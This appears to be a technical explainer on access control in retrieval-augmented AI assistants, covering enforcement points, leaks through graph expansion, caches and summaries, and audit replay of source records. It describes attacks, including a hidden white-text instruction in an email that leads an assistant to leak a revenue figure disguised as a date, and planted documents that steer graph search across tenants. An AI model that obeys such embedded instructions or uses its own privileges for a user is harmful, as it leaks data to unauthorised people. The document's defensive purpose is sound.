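# Source attribution and adversarial testing for checking access control in retrieval-augmented AI systems

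## What does it mean for a retrieval system to respect permissions?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document collection and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which uses them to answer. A team at Facebook AI Research introduced RAG in 2020 (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*), and many organisations now use it to let employees ask questions about internal documents without training a model on them. A contract or salary file usually has an access control list (ACL) in the repository where it is stored, which names the users and groups who may read it. A RAG system respects permissions when each person's answers draw only on documents that person may read.

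### From document to answer

Suppose a junior analyst in a finance department, an example from the 2026 blog post *Authorization Before Retrieval*, asks the company assistant how this year's bonus budget works. Most of the processing happens before she types anything. An ingestion program copies files from repositories such as SharePoint, Google Drive or Confluence and cuts each file into passages, often called "chunks", which the system indexes and retrieves. Passage size is a compromise because, according to Mu and colleagues, long passages obscure the central idea and short ones break up the meaning. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. The vectors go into an index, along with whatever metadata the engineers chose to carry over.

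When the analyst asks a question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector. The retriever compares this vector with the stored ones and picks the closest passages, which a second model, called a reranker, often reorders more precisely. The system then pastes the top few passages, usually a fixed number k, into the context, which is all the text the language model receives for one answer, including any earlier conversation. The language model writes its reply from this context, and the application, not the analyst, chooses the passages in it.

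If an employee without access to a board paper clicked on it in SharePoint, SharePoint would check the access control list (ACL) and refuse to open it. That check does not cover the copied passages in the retrieval index. Unless the ingestion program also copied the permissions and a later component checks them, nothing prevents the system from showing the employee those passages. The guide for RAG developers from OpenFGA, an open-source authorization system, describes two synchronisation jobs: one copies content into the vector database, and the other copies permissions into the authorization system. Both have to stay up to date with the source.

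### Relevance and permission

A common way to measure closeness is cosine similarity. For a query vector q and a passage vector p it is

$$\text{sim}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

Neither of the formula's two inputs identifies the user, so the analyst and the chief financial officer get the same ranking if they type the same words. Switching to keyword or hybrid search doesn't help, because *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) points out that these methods also rank by relevance alone. The forbidden passage may well be the best match. A memo on executive bonuses closely matches a question about the bonus budget, probably more closely than the general guidance that the analyst is allowed to see.

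Arceo and Narsing write down what a correct search should return instead. Let D be the document collection, q the query, u the user, θ a relevance threshold and P(u,d) a policy that yields either "permit" or "deny" for user u and document d. Secure retrieval returns the set

$$\{\,d\in D:\ \text{relevance}(q,d)>\theta\ \wedge\ P(u,d)=\text{permit}\,\}$$

A retrieval system that respects permissions returns the documents that are relevant to the query and that the policy permits the user to see. It can fail by returning a document the policy denies, which is a leak, or by leaving out a relevant document the policy permits, which is a false denial. False denials deserve attention because a system could avoid every leak by returning nothing.

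Most systems retrieve the k best passages rather than everything above a threshold, so the order of the relevance and permission tests matters. Suppose k is ten and the analyst may read only two of the ten best matches. If the system checks permissions after the search, her answer draws on only those two, even if the index holds eight more good passages that she may read, ranked slightly lower. If it checks permissions first, her answer draws on ten. Neither order leaks restricted passages, but checking permissions after the search can leave too few passages for a good answer, and this effect grows with the collection.

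The policy P can take several forms. The simplest is an access control list (ACL), where the system looks up the document and checks whether the user or one of her groups is on its list. Three other forms are common.

- Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles such as editor or administrator, and users get them by holding the role. OpenFGA's *Authorization Concepts* notes that this suits flat arrangements and breaks down with hierarchies and individual sharing.
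- Attribute-based access control evaluates a rule over properties of the user, the document and sometimes the circumstances. In the US standards agency's guide, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, give the rule that all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the records of heart patients. A new nurse gets access by having those attributes, and nobody edits the rule or the records.
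- Relationship-based access control follows links between users and objects: a person may view a document if she may view the folder that contains it.

Real policies mix these. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a system built around a largely medical and administrative document collection, first denies anyone without an active role, then anyone whose role carries no authority in its context, then anyone whose role is missing from the document's permitted list. Finally, for more sensitive documents about a particular subject, such as a patient, the requester must also be assigned to that subject. A clinician with a permitted role is therefore still denied a sensitive document about a patient they aren't assigned to. The system returns the rule behind the denial along with the decision.

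All of this depends on authentication, which establishes who is asking. P covers only the next step, authorization, which determines what that person may do.

### Where the check can sit

An enforcement point is where the system checks a permission and admits or refuses a document. A RAG system has roughly four possible enforcement points between the index and the user's screen.

The earliest point at which a system can enforce permissions is the search itself. Each passage carries permission metadata, and the database considers only passages whose metadata match the user. In one method, which OpenFGA calls pre-filtering, the application gets a list of every document the user may view from the authorization system and passes it to the search as a filter. This works well when the list is short. *Authorization Before Retrieval* describes an alternative using Cedar, a policy language. The software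 evaluates the policy with the user filled in and the document left blank, which leaves a condition on documents, such as "department is finance and classification is not restricted". The application then translates that condition into a database filter. This Cedar feature was still experimental in January 2026, but it removes the need to list thousands of documents.

A blunter version gives each group of readers a separate index. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, rate this as the strongest isolation, but note that the duplicated storage multiplies with the number of boundaries. Separate indexes suit tenants (customers or business units that share a system but whose data must stay apart) better than they suit a company where every project has its own mix of readers. Metadata filters handle such mixtures more easily, but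 they rely on a copy of the permissions, so a policy change may mean rewriting the metadata on many passages.

The next place to check permissions is between the search and the model. The search returns candidates from the whole collection, the application checks each one with the authorization system, and only the permitted passages go into the context. In an example from OpenFGA's guide, a user named Carl runs a search that finds three documents. He may view only the roadmap, so the pipeline drops the other two. The guide describes this as the most common approach and recommends fetching two or three times as many candidates as the answer needs.

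Darapaneni and colleagues judge filtering after the search insufficient on its own for regulated data, because the database has already returned the forbidden passage and only one filter keeps it from the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG protection research, concludes more generally that late checks are far riskier than early ones. When the filter works, the model receives nothing forbidden, whether the filtering happens during the search or after it. The two approaches differ in what happens when the filter fails, and in what other components (caches, logs, a reranker) handle before a late filter runs. A late check can also use current permissions instead of relying on metadata written at the last synchronisation. The sensible design probably uses both, as does Arceo and Narsing's software, which filters again after the search even where the database has already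 filtered.

A system can also filter the output, scanning the finished answer for things the user should not see. By then the model has read the forbidden text, and the scanner has to recognise it in whatever form it appears. For example, the model might tell the analyst that the senior pool is about three times the size of last year's, in a sentence with no name, no classification label and possibly no phrase from the memo. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes output filters as reactive and as lacking provenance, meaning information about which input caused the offending text. To judge the sentence, the filter would need information about which passage it came from and whether the analyst may read that passage. A system with that information could have withheld the passage before the model read it. Output filters are still useful as a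 backstop, particularly for a salary table that somebody left in a document open to everyone, which no permission check would stop.

The weakest arrangement retrieves documents without regard to the user's permissions and relies on a prompt telling the model not to reveal restricted content. *Authorization Before Retrieval* states that "Prompts describe intent; they do not enforce authority." The model receives the instruction and a confidential memo as one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt; they predict the next piece of text from everything before it. An instruction can therefore make disclosure less likely but can't rule it out, and a user can keep rephrasing the question.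 *ARBITER* (2025), which tests AI-driven filters as a supplement to role-based permissions, warns that models may misread access boundaries or disregard system instructions, and acknowledges that its own filters are not yet good enough to deploy.

Arceo and Narsing treat the model as able to leak anything in its context, so they enforce permissions before building the context. This seems like the right standard for measuring a system, because the guarantee then depends on ordinary code whose decisions engineers can inspect. However, it covers only the text that retrieval supplies, not what the model learned in training.

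### Acting for someone with fewer rights

A permission check can be in the right place and still test the wrong party's permissions. *The Confused Deputy*, a short note by Hardy, gives the classic example, from a company called Tymshare that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's request, and had no way to specify which one it was using.

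A RAG service is in the same position. To index the company's documents, it needs an account that can read nearly all of them, but it acts for people who can read only a few. Siu and colleagues formally define the fault as an agent acting on a resource that it may access but the user commanding it may not. In their example, an employee with no rights to the HR database asks for everyone's salaries. The agent has those rights for administrative work, so if it runs the query under its own account, the query is allowed.

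Adding an ACL does not fix this, because an ACL checks only the identity it receives. The service must evaluate P(u,d) with the analyst as u, never itself. This is harder when the model can start further searches or open files on its own, because each call must carry the analyst's identity. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the wording of its prompt, and that a hostile request may arrive inside a document the agent reads. Code that the model cannot alter must therefore pass the analyst's identity from the login to the enforcement point.

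### Permissions applied and permissions set

Suppose the filter receives the analyst's identity, runs as part of the search, and admits only documents whose ACLs include her. She may still receive the memo on executive bonuses if someone saved it in a folder open to all staff. The retrieval system would have worked correctly, because the memo's permissions allowed her to read it.

There are therefore two separate questions: whether the system applies the permissions as written in the source repository, and whether those permissions are right. A program can answer much of the first by comparing what the system retrieved, and for whom, with the repository's ACLs. If an owner removed the analyst from a document this morning and the index still holds yesterday's list, the system is not applying the permissions as written, even if it follows its own copy exactly. Answering the second question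 requires comparing the ACLs with what the organisation intends, which often nobody has written down. Granting wider permissions than intended is called oversharing, and the person who can correct it is usually the document's owner, not the engineer who runs the search.

Two checks mainly address the first question. One uses a source record, which stores who asked for a given answer, which passages the system retrieved and gave to the model, and which permission decisions it made. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing enterprise AI, would keep at least the query, the identity, the decision with a reason code, and the identifiers and versions of the sources. An auditor can use this record to re-evaluate whether the user was allowed to read each passage at the time. The other check uses probes, which are test queries sent from an account whose correct permissions are known. For example,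 a tester signs in with the junior analyst's rights, asks about executive bonuses in many different ways, and examines the results. Source records only cover questions that real users have asked, to the extent that the logging is complete, so probes are useful for testing questions that nobody has asked yet.

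## Where does permission enforcement break down?

Permission enforcement can fail anywhere between the repository and the answer. In most of these failures, the document's own ACL is correct.

### Labels that go missing or out of date

A document can lose its permissions when the ingestion program copies it. The program may read the permissions set on a file but miss the ones the file inherits from its folder. It may attach the permissions to the document's entry in the index but not to the passages cut from it. Or two repositories may each have a group called "Finance", one with twelve members and the other with four hundred, and the program may treat them as one group. This mistake is hard to notice because every passage has permissions that look normal. Someone has to compare the index with the repositories to find it.

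Missing labels are easier to find, but the system still needs a rule for them. A fail-open system admits passages with no permission data. In an experiment in *Protection Is Not One Event*, this let restricted text back into answers. A fail-closed system rejects these passages, so a faulty connector causes false denials. Failing closed is safer and makes the fault easier to discover, because users complain about documents they can't find but rarely about documents they should not have received.

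A label can also become outdated soon after the program copies it. Suppose the job that copies permissions starts every hour and takes up to ten minutes. At 9:05 the owner of the executive bonus memo removes the junior analyst from its ACL. At 9:20 SharePoint blocks her from opening the memo, but the index still has the list from 9:00, so the assistant answers her question from the memo. The next job copies the change to the index by 10:10. In general, if a job starts every Δ minutes and takes up to δ minutes to finish, a revocation can take up to Δ + δ minutes to reach the index, which is 70 minutes here. New permissions can take just as long, but that delay only causes false denials.

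How the index stores groups also affects how quickly a removal takes effect. If it stores the group's name and the system looks up the analyst's groups when she runs a query, she loses the group's access as soon as the directory is updated. If it stores a list of individual members with each passage, the system has to update the list for every passage the group could read, and she keeps her access to each passage until its list is updated.

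Checking candidates against the repository's current permissions shortens the delay to seconds, but permissions can still change between the check and the use of the text. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* describes the same problem in delegation, where an agent may act on authority that has lapsed since the check. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Liu (2026) proposes a design for assistants that remember conversations. It uses one fixed snapshot of the permissions for each call to the model. A revocation takes effect from the next call, and a retry counts as a new call. This doesn't close the gap, but it establishes which permissions applied to a given answer, information required for a later replay.

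### Searching first and filtering later

A working filter after the search, as in the pipeline that OpenFGA describes, keeps forbidden passages out of the context, although a reranker on another company's servers may already have processed them. The bigger risk is that something skips the filter. For example, if the permission service times out, an error handler may pass on all the candidates unchecked. An engineer may also add a function that opens a full document by its identifier and forget to call the filter from it. A filter in the user's own application protects very little, since a modified client can leave it out. Liu proves that no forbidden item reaches the model, assuming that every path from storage to the context goes through the check. This assumption must hold across the whole codebase, which gets harder to ensure as people add features.

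Namboothiri, who has studied access control in systems with several AI agents, argues for authorization-first retrieval, which applies permissions before the search. Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026) reports an exposure rate of 86.1%. *Protection Is Not One Event*, which catalogues what each study measured, lists this figure as a structural leak rate that counts unauthorised passages retrieved. The figure therefore describes what the search returned and doesn't establish the share of questions for which the model read forbidden text. The model would have received much the same text as the search returned if there was no later filter, but it might have read none of the unauthorised passages if a working filter removed them first.

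The survey separately lists leaks in answers, at 41.3% and 29.5%, which Namboothiri detected by matching keywords. These rates suggest that plenty of forbidden text reached the model, since a model that never received a passage would rarely reproduce its keywords unless they also appeared in the question or in a permitted passage. When authorization came first, all three figures fell to zero, as expected, because a search that never considers forbidden documents can't return them.

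### From a permitted passage to a forbidden one

After the vector search, some systems collect related material by following links in a knowledge graph, which connects passages to the people, companies and computer systems they mention. This helps with questions whose answers are spread across several documents, but the links can also lead from a passage the user is allowed to read to one she isn't.

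*Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) gives the example of an engineer at a company, Acme, who asks what infrastructure a login service depends on. The vector search checks permissions and returns only Acme's documents, which mention the login service. The graph links that service to a supplier, CloudCorp, which also appears in another company's confidential incident reports. The system adds those reports to the engineer's context. The permission check on the vector search worked, but the graph search had access to everything, like the compiler in Hardy's story.

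The underlying cause is that passages have labels but entities such as CloudCorp do not. Documents from several tenants mention CloudCorp, so it belongs to no single tenant, and graph-building software usually gives it no owner. Once the search reaches CloudCorp, nothing stops it from continuing into any passage that mentions CloudCorp.

Thornton defines several measures of the problem. An item x in the context is sensitive for user u if it belongs to another tenant or if its sensitivity level is above u's clearance. Retrieval Pivot Risk (RPR) is the probability that the context S(q) for a query q, drawn from a set of queries Q, contains at least one such item:

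$$\text{RPR}(u)=\Pr_{q\sim Q}\big[\exists\,x\in S(q):\ \text{Sensitive}(x,u)\big]$$

In practice this is the share of test queries that leak. The Amplification Factor (AF) compares the average number of sensitive items per query, L, with and without the graph step. Vector search alone leaked nothing, so the plain ratio would divide by zero, and Thornton puts a small constant ε in the denominator instead:

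$$\text{AF}(\varepsilon)=\frac{E[L_{\text{hybrid}}]}{\max(E[L_{\text{vector}}],\,\varepsilon)}$$

The factor depends heavily on the choice of ε. Ordinary queries leaked an average of 16.0 items, which gives a factor of 160 with ε = 0.1 but 32 with ε = 0.5. Queries written to exploit shared entities leaked an average of 19.4 items, which gives a factor of 194 with ε = 0.1. The plain counts are more informative, and Thornton also treats them as the main measure of size.

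Pivot Depth (PD) is the smallest number of links between the starting point and the first sensitive item. Every leak had a PD of two, with one link from the permitted passage to a shared entity and another from that entity to the forbidden passage. Thornton's formal definition starts counting at the entity, which would give a PD of one, but the reported results count from the passage. A graph with richer links between entities might leak at greater depths.

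Thornton measured leakage in three collections. The first consists of invented company documents. The second contains real emails from the energy company Enron, with each department treated as a tenant. The third contains annual reports that companies filed with the US securities regulator, with each industry treated as a tenant.

| Collection | Queries that leaked | RPR without a graph check | Sensitive items per query | RPR with a graph check |
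|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented documents (1,000 documents, 4 tenants) | 334 of 350 | 0.954 | 16.0 of 110 | 0 |
| Enron (50,000 emails, 5 departments) | 139 of 200 | 0.695 | 7.1 of 45 | 0 |
| Company filings (887 sections, 4 industries) | 17 of 200 | 0.085 | 0.4 of 39 | 0 |

The 334 leaks in the first row came from ordinary questions, such as a request to summarise a supplier's contract, with no malicious documents in the collection. Thornton also planted documents designed to steer the graph search towards other tenants. Every test query then leaked, but the average was about 20.5 items per query, hardly more than without the planted documents, because the system limits the number of graph items.

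The leak rate depends on the collection, so an organisation shouldn't expect 95% from its own. Thornton attributes the differences to how densely shared entities connect the tenants, but three collections are weak evidence for that. Deliberately shared suppliers and staff don't explain all the leaks, because 93% of queries still leaked when Thornton rebuilt the invented collection without them. The name-recognition software had also picked out dates, sums of money and generic terms, which linked unrelated documents.

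The remedy is to check permissions again on everything the graph search returns. Thornton calls this per-hop authorization, although the tested version lets the search run freely and then removes every item that belongs to another tenant or exceeds the user's clearance. Measured leakage fell to zero in all three collections, with less than a millisecond of extra delay. The check also reduced the available context. In the invented collection, the number of permitted items per query fell from 94 to 56 because entities have no tenant label and therefore all failed the check.

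Thornton attributes the success to this loss of entities, which cuts the path at its first link. But the check runs after the search has finished, so it must remove the forbidden passage because of that passage's own label. If so, a system could probably keep its entities and check only the passages at the end of each path. Thornton proposes a similar design but has not tested it. This design could still leak another tenant's information, because an entity's entry in the context includes up to three of its relations to other entities, and those relations may come from another tenant's document. Thornton's leak counts exclude entities, so they would not include such leaks.

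The repeated check can fail if its labels are wrong. Thornton randomly changed the sensitivity labels of up to 5% of graph items and still measured no leakage, which the paper attributes mostly to the tenant check. But an Acme document whose label changed from restricted to public would pass both the tenant check and the sensitivity check. The test may have measured no leakage because no such document came up, or because the scoring also relied on the changed labels. The test also did not change tenant labels.

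When Thornton limited the graph search to 25 items, leakage disappeared even without a permission check, because the search stopped before it reached other tenants. With a limit of 50, about 66% of queries leaked, and with 100, about 93% did. Tests run at the 25-item limit would therefore find nothing, and the leak would appear if someone later raised the limit to improve the answers.

### When several people read the answer

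A permission check normally covers one user, but several people may read the answer. Suppose the analyst's manager asks the assistant about bonuses in a group chat. The manager is allowed to read the executive bonus memo, so the check passes, and the assistant posts its answer where the analyst can see it.

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper from Microsoft, propose what they call participant-aware access control. The system may give a document to the model only if everyone involved in the interaction may read it. If V is the set of participants and P is the access policy, the rule is

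$$\text{admit } d \iff P(u,d)=\text{permit for every } u\in V$$

For an email, V includes the sender and all recipients. For a shared document, V includes everyone who can read it, whether or not they are working on it at the time.

In their main example, the other participant is actively trying to get information. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message, perhaps in white text on a white background, telling her assistant to look up the revenue of Project X in millions and propose that number as the date. When Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply, it searches her mailbox, finds that the revenue is $7 million, and suggests meeting on 7 May. Alice sees a harmless date and sends the reply. A check on Alice's permissions finds nothing wrong, because she may read everything the assistant retrieved. To catch the leak, a filter on the output would have to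 recognise that the date encodes a revenue figure.

Under the participant-aware rule, Bob would also need access to the revenue document. He doesn't have it, so the assistant must leave the document out or, if Alice reviews drafts before they are sent, ask for her consent to use it. The rule's main advantage is that it depends on who will receive the answer, so it works without detecting the hidden instruction. Bhatt and colleagues point out that Alice's manager might legitimately ask for the same revenue figure, so the request alone doesn't show whether it is an attack.

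Each extra participant can only shrink the set of usable documents. When Alice writes to someone outside the company, the assistant may have little to use beyond public material and their earlier correspondence. Asking for consent makes some documents usable again, but people who see many such requests may approve them without reading. A colleague who joins the group chat next week can also scroll back to an answer that the system checked only against this week's members. Bhatt and colleagues argue for the rule but don't measure its effect on retrieval. The part of their work that Microsoft has released, in Copilot Tuning, applies a similar principle to training models on company documents.

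Liu measures a closely related rule. The assistant labels each item it learns with the people present at the time, who form the item's audience. It later uses the item only if everyone in the current conversation belongs to that audience. For example, Bob can ask in private about something he heard in a group, but the assistant won't give him what Alice told it alone. If the system can't establish who is present, it uses only public items. Liu also allows explicit permission to add people to a particular item's audience.

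Liu tested this on 10,000 computer-generated conversation histories. When the assistant retrieved items by relevance alone, 82% of its contexts contained something that at least one person present was not entitled to see. With the audience check, none of 200,000 contexts contained such an item. The check also raised the share of relevant permitted items among the top five by 0.30 (on a scale from 0 to 1), because forbidden items no longer took up places. The histories deliberately include similar facts about other people, so the 82% is not an estimate for ordinary office chats. The zero result depends on the messaging service identifying everyone correctly, which Liu assumes.

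### Copies that outlast the permission

Even if every search respects permissions, cached answers can expose restricted information. Many systems cache answers to save money and reuse them when someone asks a similar question. If the cache compares only the questions, the junior analyst may receive the chief financial officer's answer about bonuses, with no search and therefore no permission check. Keeping a separate cache for each user prevents this, but the analyst could still get her own cached answer from Monday after losing access on Tuesday. A safer design stores the list of sources with each cached answer and checks that the reader still has access to them before every reuse.

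Conversation history has the same weakness. If the assistant retrieved the bonus memo for the analyst's first question, the memo's text may still be in the context for her fifth, even if the owner has since removed her from the ACL. A check that covers only new search results will pass, because the new search returns nothing forbidden.

Summaries are harder because a summary is a new text with no ACL of its own. Suppose an assistant combines notes from a meeting with Alice and Bob with something Alice told it privately. Under Liu's rules, the system may write a separate summary for each audience, or restrict the combined summary to people who belong to every source's audience, which here includes Alice but not Bob. If it has no record of where some of the material came from, it must not create the summary. Special permissions for a source don't carry over to the summary, since they might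 end while the summary remains. If someone revokes a source, the summary becomes unusable too. This requires the system to store the sources of every summary, including summaries of summaries.

Deleting a document may not remove it from the index either. Vector databases often use a structure called HNSW, which links each vector to its near neighbours to speed up searches. Removing a vector would disturb those links, so the database may only mark it as deleted and skip it in searches. *Ghost Vectors* (2026), by Chakraborttii and colleagues, shows that such vectors stay in the index until someone rebuilds it, and that an attacker can partly reconstruct the original text from them. According to *Protection Is Not One Event*, the reconstructed text scored 0.207 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the original wording, and a protection scheme based on rotating keys reduced the score to zero.

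On clinical notes, the score was only 0.009 even without protection. The survey rightly attributes this to a weak attack, because the reconstruction tool handled medical language poorly and a better one might recover more. The attack requires access to the stored vectors, which ordinary users of the assistant don't have, so the risk comes mainly from administrators, backups and anyone who breaks into the database. Questions typed into the chat would not reveal this weakness.

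### The Copilot confidential-email fault

Some systems have to follow other rules besides ACLs. In early 2026 a fault caused Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, to summarise emails labelled confidential. Unlike an ACL, a confidentiality label can keep an assistant from using a message that the person asking is allowed to open. The fault therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone saw mail they could not already open, but the assistant still used messages that the label should have excluded. A replay against ACLs alone would miss this kind of fault because it tests only whether the user was allowed to read the message.

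The table lists where an auditor or tester could see each failure, and where it would stay hidden.

| Failure | Where it becomes visible | Where it stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong label | Comparison of the index's labels with the repository's ACLs | Any check that relies on the index's labels |
| Late revocation | Comparison of the times of the revocation and the answer; a probe sent just after a revocation | Replay against the index's old copy of the ACL |
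| Skipped filter after the search | The context | The candidate list, which contains forbidden passages even when the filter works |
| Graph expansion | The context after the graph step | The results of the vector search |
| Several readers | Comparison of the context with the permissions of everyone who received the answer | A record that names only the person who asked |
| Reused cached answer | The cache's log; a probe that repeats another user's question | The search log, which has no entry for the answer |
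| Old conversation text | The full context, including earlier turns | The latest search results |
| Summary of restricted material | The stored list of the summary's sources | The summary's text, which has no ACL |
| Deleted vector still in the index | The database's stored files | Answers and source records |
| Confidentiality label not applied | Comparison of the context with the label on each source | Replay against ACLs alone |

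## What must a source record hold for an auditor to check it?

A skipped filter, a graph search that goes too far and old conversation text can all put a forbidden passage in the context. To find these failures afterwards, an auditor needs a stored list of what the context contained. Many systems store a list of "sources", but that word can refer to four different lists.

### Four lists of sources

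Suppose the junior analyst asks about the bonus budget and the search returns twenty passages. A filter removes two that she may not read. The reranker picks the best five of the remaining eighteen, and the application pastes them into the context. The model takes its main figure from one of the five and cites two. "Sources" could then mean:

- the passages the search found (twenty)
- the passages the application gave to the model (five, plus any text left from earlier turns)
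- the passages that influenced the answer (at least one, possibly all five)
- the passages the answer cites (two).

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they are in use, also distinguishes between the documents retrieved, the content passed to the model and the citations the model produces. All four vendors in the survey offer citations, but the model generates them and nothing independently verifies them.

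A permission audit needs the list of passages given to the model. Once a forbidden passage is in the context, the model can use it in this answer or a later one without citing it. A list of the passages that influenced the answer would better reflect what the analyst learned, but engineers can only estimate influence, and the access rule doesn't depend on it. The rule limits what the system may use on her behalf, so giving the model a forbidden passage is a violation even if the passage doesn't affect the answer.

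If the system filters late, the auditor also needs the list of passages found, because a reranker or a cache may have handled forbidden passages before the filter ran. The two lists together also help find false denials. Of the fifteen passages in the example that were found but never reached the model, the filter removed two and the reranker dropped thirteen. If the record gives the reason for each removal, the auditor can check whether the analyst lacked access to the two that the filter removed.

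### The fields of the record

Engineers have to choose the source record's fields before anyone asks a question. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with persistent memory, notes that if a system didn't record where its information came from, an auditor can only inspect the system's present state and guess which retrieved item led to a past action.

| Field | What it lets an auditor decide |
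|---|---|
| User, with group memberships at the time | Whose permissions to test, and whether the system used an outdated membership |
| Identity of the service account that ran the search | Whether the search used the analyst's rights or the service's own much wider ones |
| Query | What the user was looking for, and whether a tester can reproduce the search |
| Document and passage identifiers, with versions | Exactly which text the model received |
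| Permission decision, with the reason and the policy version | Whether the system followed its own rule, and which rule that was |
| Time of the permission check and of the call to the model | Which state of the permissions applies |
| Model and version | Which model received the text, and which company runs it |
| Answer identifier | Which answer the record belongs to, who received it and which caches still hold it |

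A source record should include the version of each document, which is easy to leave out. If the owner added the salary figures to the bonus memo on Thursday, an answer from Wednesday can't have revealed them, but an auditor couldn't tell this from a record with only the memo's identifier. *LiveVectorLake* (2026), a design for a document index that keeps old versions, argues that current RAG systems cannot reconstruct what information was available at a given past moment.

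Darapaneni and colleagues propose a similar record for an insurance company's assistant and contrast it with ordinary performance monitoring. Monitoring data might show that a request took 1.8 seconds and used 3,100 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), but this doesn't help when a customer disputes the answer. Their record also shows whether the access filter ran, which is useful because the context can be identical whether the filter found nothing to remove or never ran.

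*Brain API* (2026), which proposes a control system for AI agents, compares a minimal log with a fuller record. The minimal log holds one request and one verdict, such as "allowed". It was enough to answer two of six questions an auditor might ask, while the fuller record was enough to answer all six. This result follows almost directly from which fields each one contains, so the comparison isn't much of an experiment. But it does illustrate that an auditor can't tell from the word "allowed" alone whether the system should have allowed the request.

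An auditor needs more fields to detect some of the failures described earlier. For a group chat, the record must list everyone who received the answer. It must also include each source's confidentiality label if the auditor is to catch a fault like the one in Copilot.

### Replay

To replay an answer from its source record, the auditor or a program does the following:

1. Read the user, the time and the list of passages in the context.
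2. Find the document that each passage came from.
3. Look up the document's ACL at that time in the repository's permission history, including permissions inherited from folders, and look up the user's groups at that time in the staff directory's history.
4. Work out whether the user could read the document. The result is "permit", "deny" or, if part of the history is missing, "unknown".
5. Flag every "deny" and list every "unknown" separately.

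In symbols, let A be the set of answers and C(a) the passages in the context of answer a. Let u and t, with the subscript a, be the user who asked and the time, and let doc(p) be the document that passage p came from. If H is the permission history, replay flags the set

$$V=\{(a,p):\ a\in A,\ p\in C(a),\ H(u_a,\text{doc}(p),t_a)=\text{deny}\}$$

The choice of history matters. Suppose the owner of the bonus memo removes the analyst from its ACL at 09:50, but the index doesn't receive the new ACL until 10:15. When the analyst asks her question at 10:00, the assistant answers from the memo.

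| Permissions used for the replay | Result for the 10:00 answer |
|---|---|
| The index's copy, as it stood at 10:00 | Permit, so the replay finds nothing |
| The repository's history, as it stood at 10:00 | Deny, so the replay finds the violation |
| The repository's permissions on the day of the audit | Depends on what has changed since |

Replaying against the index's copy only tests whether the filter followed its own data, but doing it alongside the replay against the repository helps to locate the fault. If the index's copy permits access and the repository denies it, the likely cause is a missing, wrong or late label. If both deny it, the filter failed or never ran.

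Replaying against today's permissions needs no permission history, but it wrongly flags everything that a colleague properly read before moving to another department. It also misses the analyst's 10:00 answer if the owner has since restored her access.

Not every "deny" breaks the organisation's rules. *5W1H+Which* (2026), a proposal for organising evidence about systems, gives the example of a user who submits an export job and loses access before it runs. The result is a candidate violation only if the policy requires a new check when the job runs and the deadline for the revocation to take effect has passed. The evidence must also concern the same person, resource and policy version, and no delegated permission may apply. Similarly, if the company allows thirty minutes for the index to update, the analyst's 10:00 answer is within the rules. The auditor should still report it, since the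 company may not have realised that the thirty-minute allowance permits such answers.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, says an auditor must specify four things before checking a claim: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Here, the claim might be that in March the assistant gave the model only passages that the person asking was allowed to read. The verdict is "contradicted", "supported" or "undecidable". One confirmed "deny" contradicts the claim, provided the permission history is complete for that period. To support the claim, every passage must pass, and the auditor needs evidence that the records cover every answer.

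Zhao's main example, an invented case about an agent that sends emails, shows why "unknown" needs its own category. The policy requires a person to approve each email with an attachment that goes outside the firm. When the firm moved its storage, it lost the approval log for the hour in which one such email was sent. Either nobody approved the email or the record of the approval was lost with the log, so Zhao leaves the verdict undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate fault.

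Zhao also asks who writes each record. In a replay, the retrieval application writes the source record and the repository writes the permission history, so an error in the application's permission logic can't also change the history that the auditor compares with the source record.

Suppose a month's replay covers 10,000 answers with 5 passages each, which makes 50,000 pairs of an answer and a passage, and flags 12 of them:

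$$\frac{12}{50{,}000}=0.024\%\ \text{of pairs},\qquad \frac{12}{10{,}000}=0.12\%\ \text{of answers at most}$$

The share of answers with a denied passage is lower if some answers contain several. It can't be below 0.03%, because 12 denied passages must be spread over at least three answers. If the history is missing for another 500 pairs, the share of denied pairs could be anywhere from 0.024% to 1.024%, and the auditor should report the whole range. The pattern of denials matters as much as the rate because it can indicate the cause. Twelve denials that all involve the bonus memo between 09:50 and 10:15 point to one slow update, while twelve spread over twelve departments suggest a fault in the filter.

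Regulation gives little guidance on these details. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to support automatic logging, but Zhao notes that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The duty applies from December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. Whether a document assistant counts as high-risk depends on its use.

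### What Microsoft records for Copilot

Microsoft's compliance service, Purview, automatically creates an audit record when someone uses Copilot, unless the organisation has turned auditing off. The table compares the ideal record with the fields that Microsoft documents.

| Ideal field | Copilot audit record |
|---|---|
| User and time | Present |
| Group memberships | Not listed |
| Service account | Identifiers of the application and any agent, but not the account that ran the search |
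| Query | An identifier for each message, without the text |
| Documents | Identifier, name, address, type and sensitivity label of each file, email or other item |
| Passages and document versions | Not listed |
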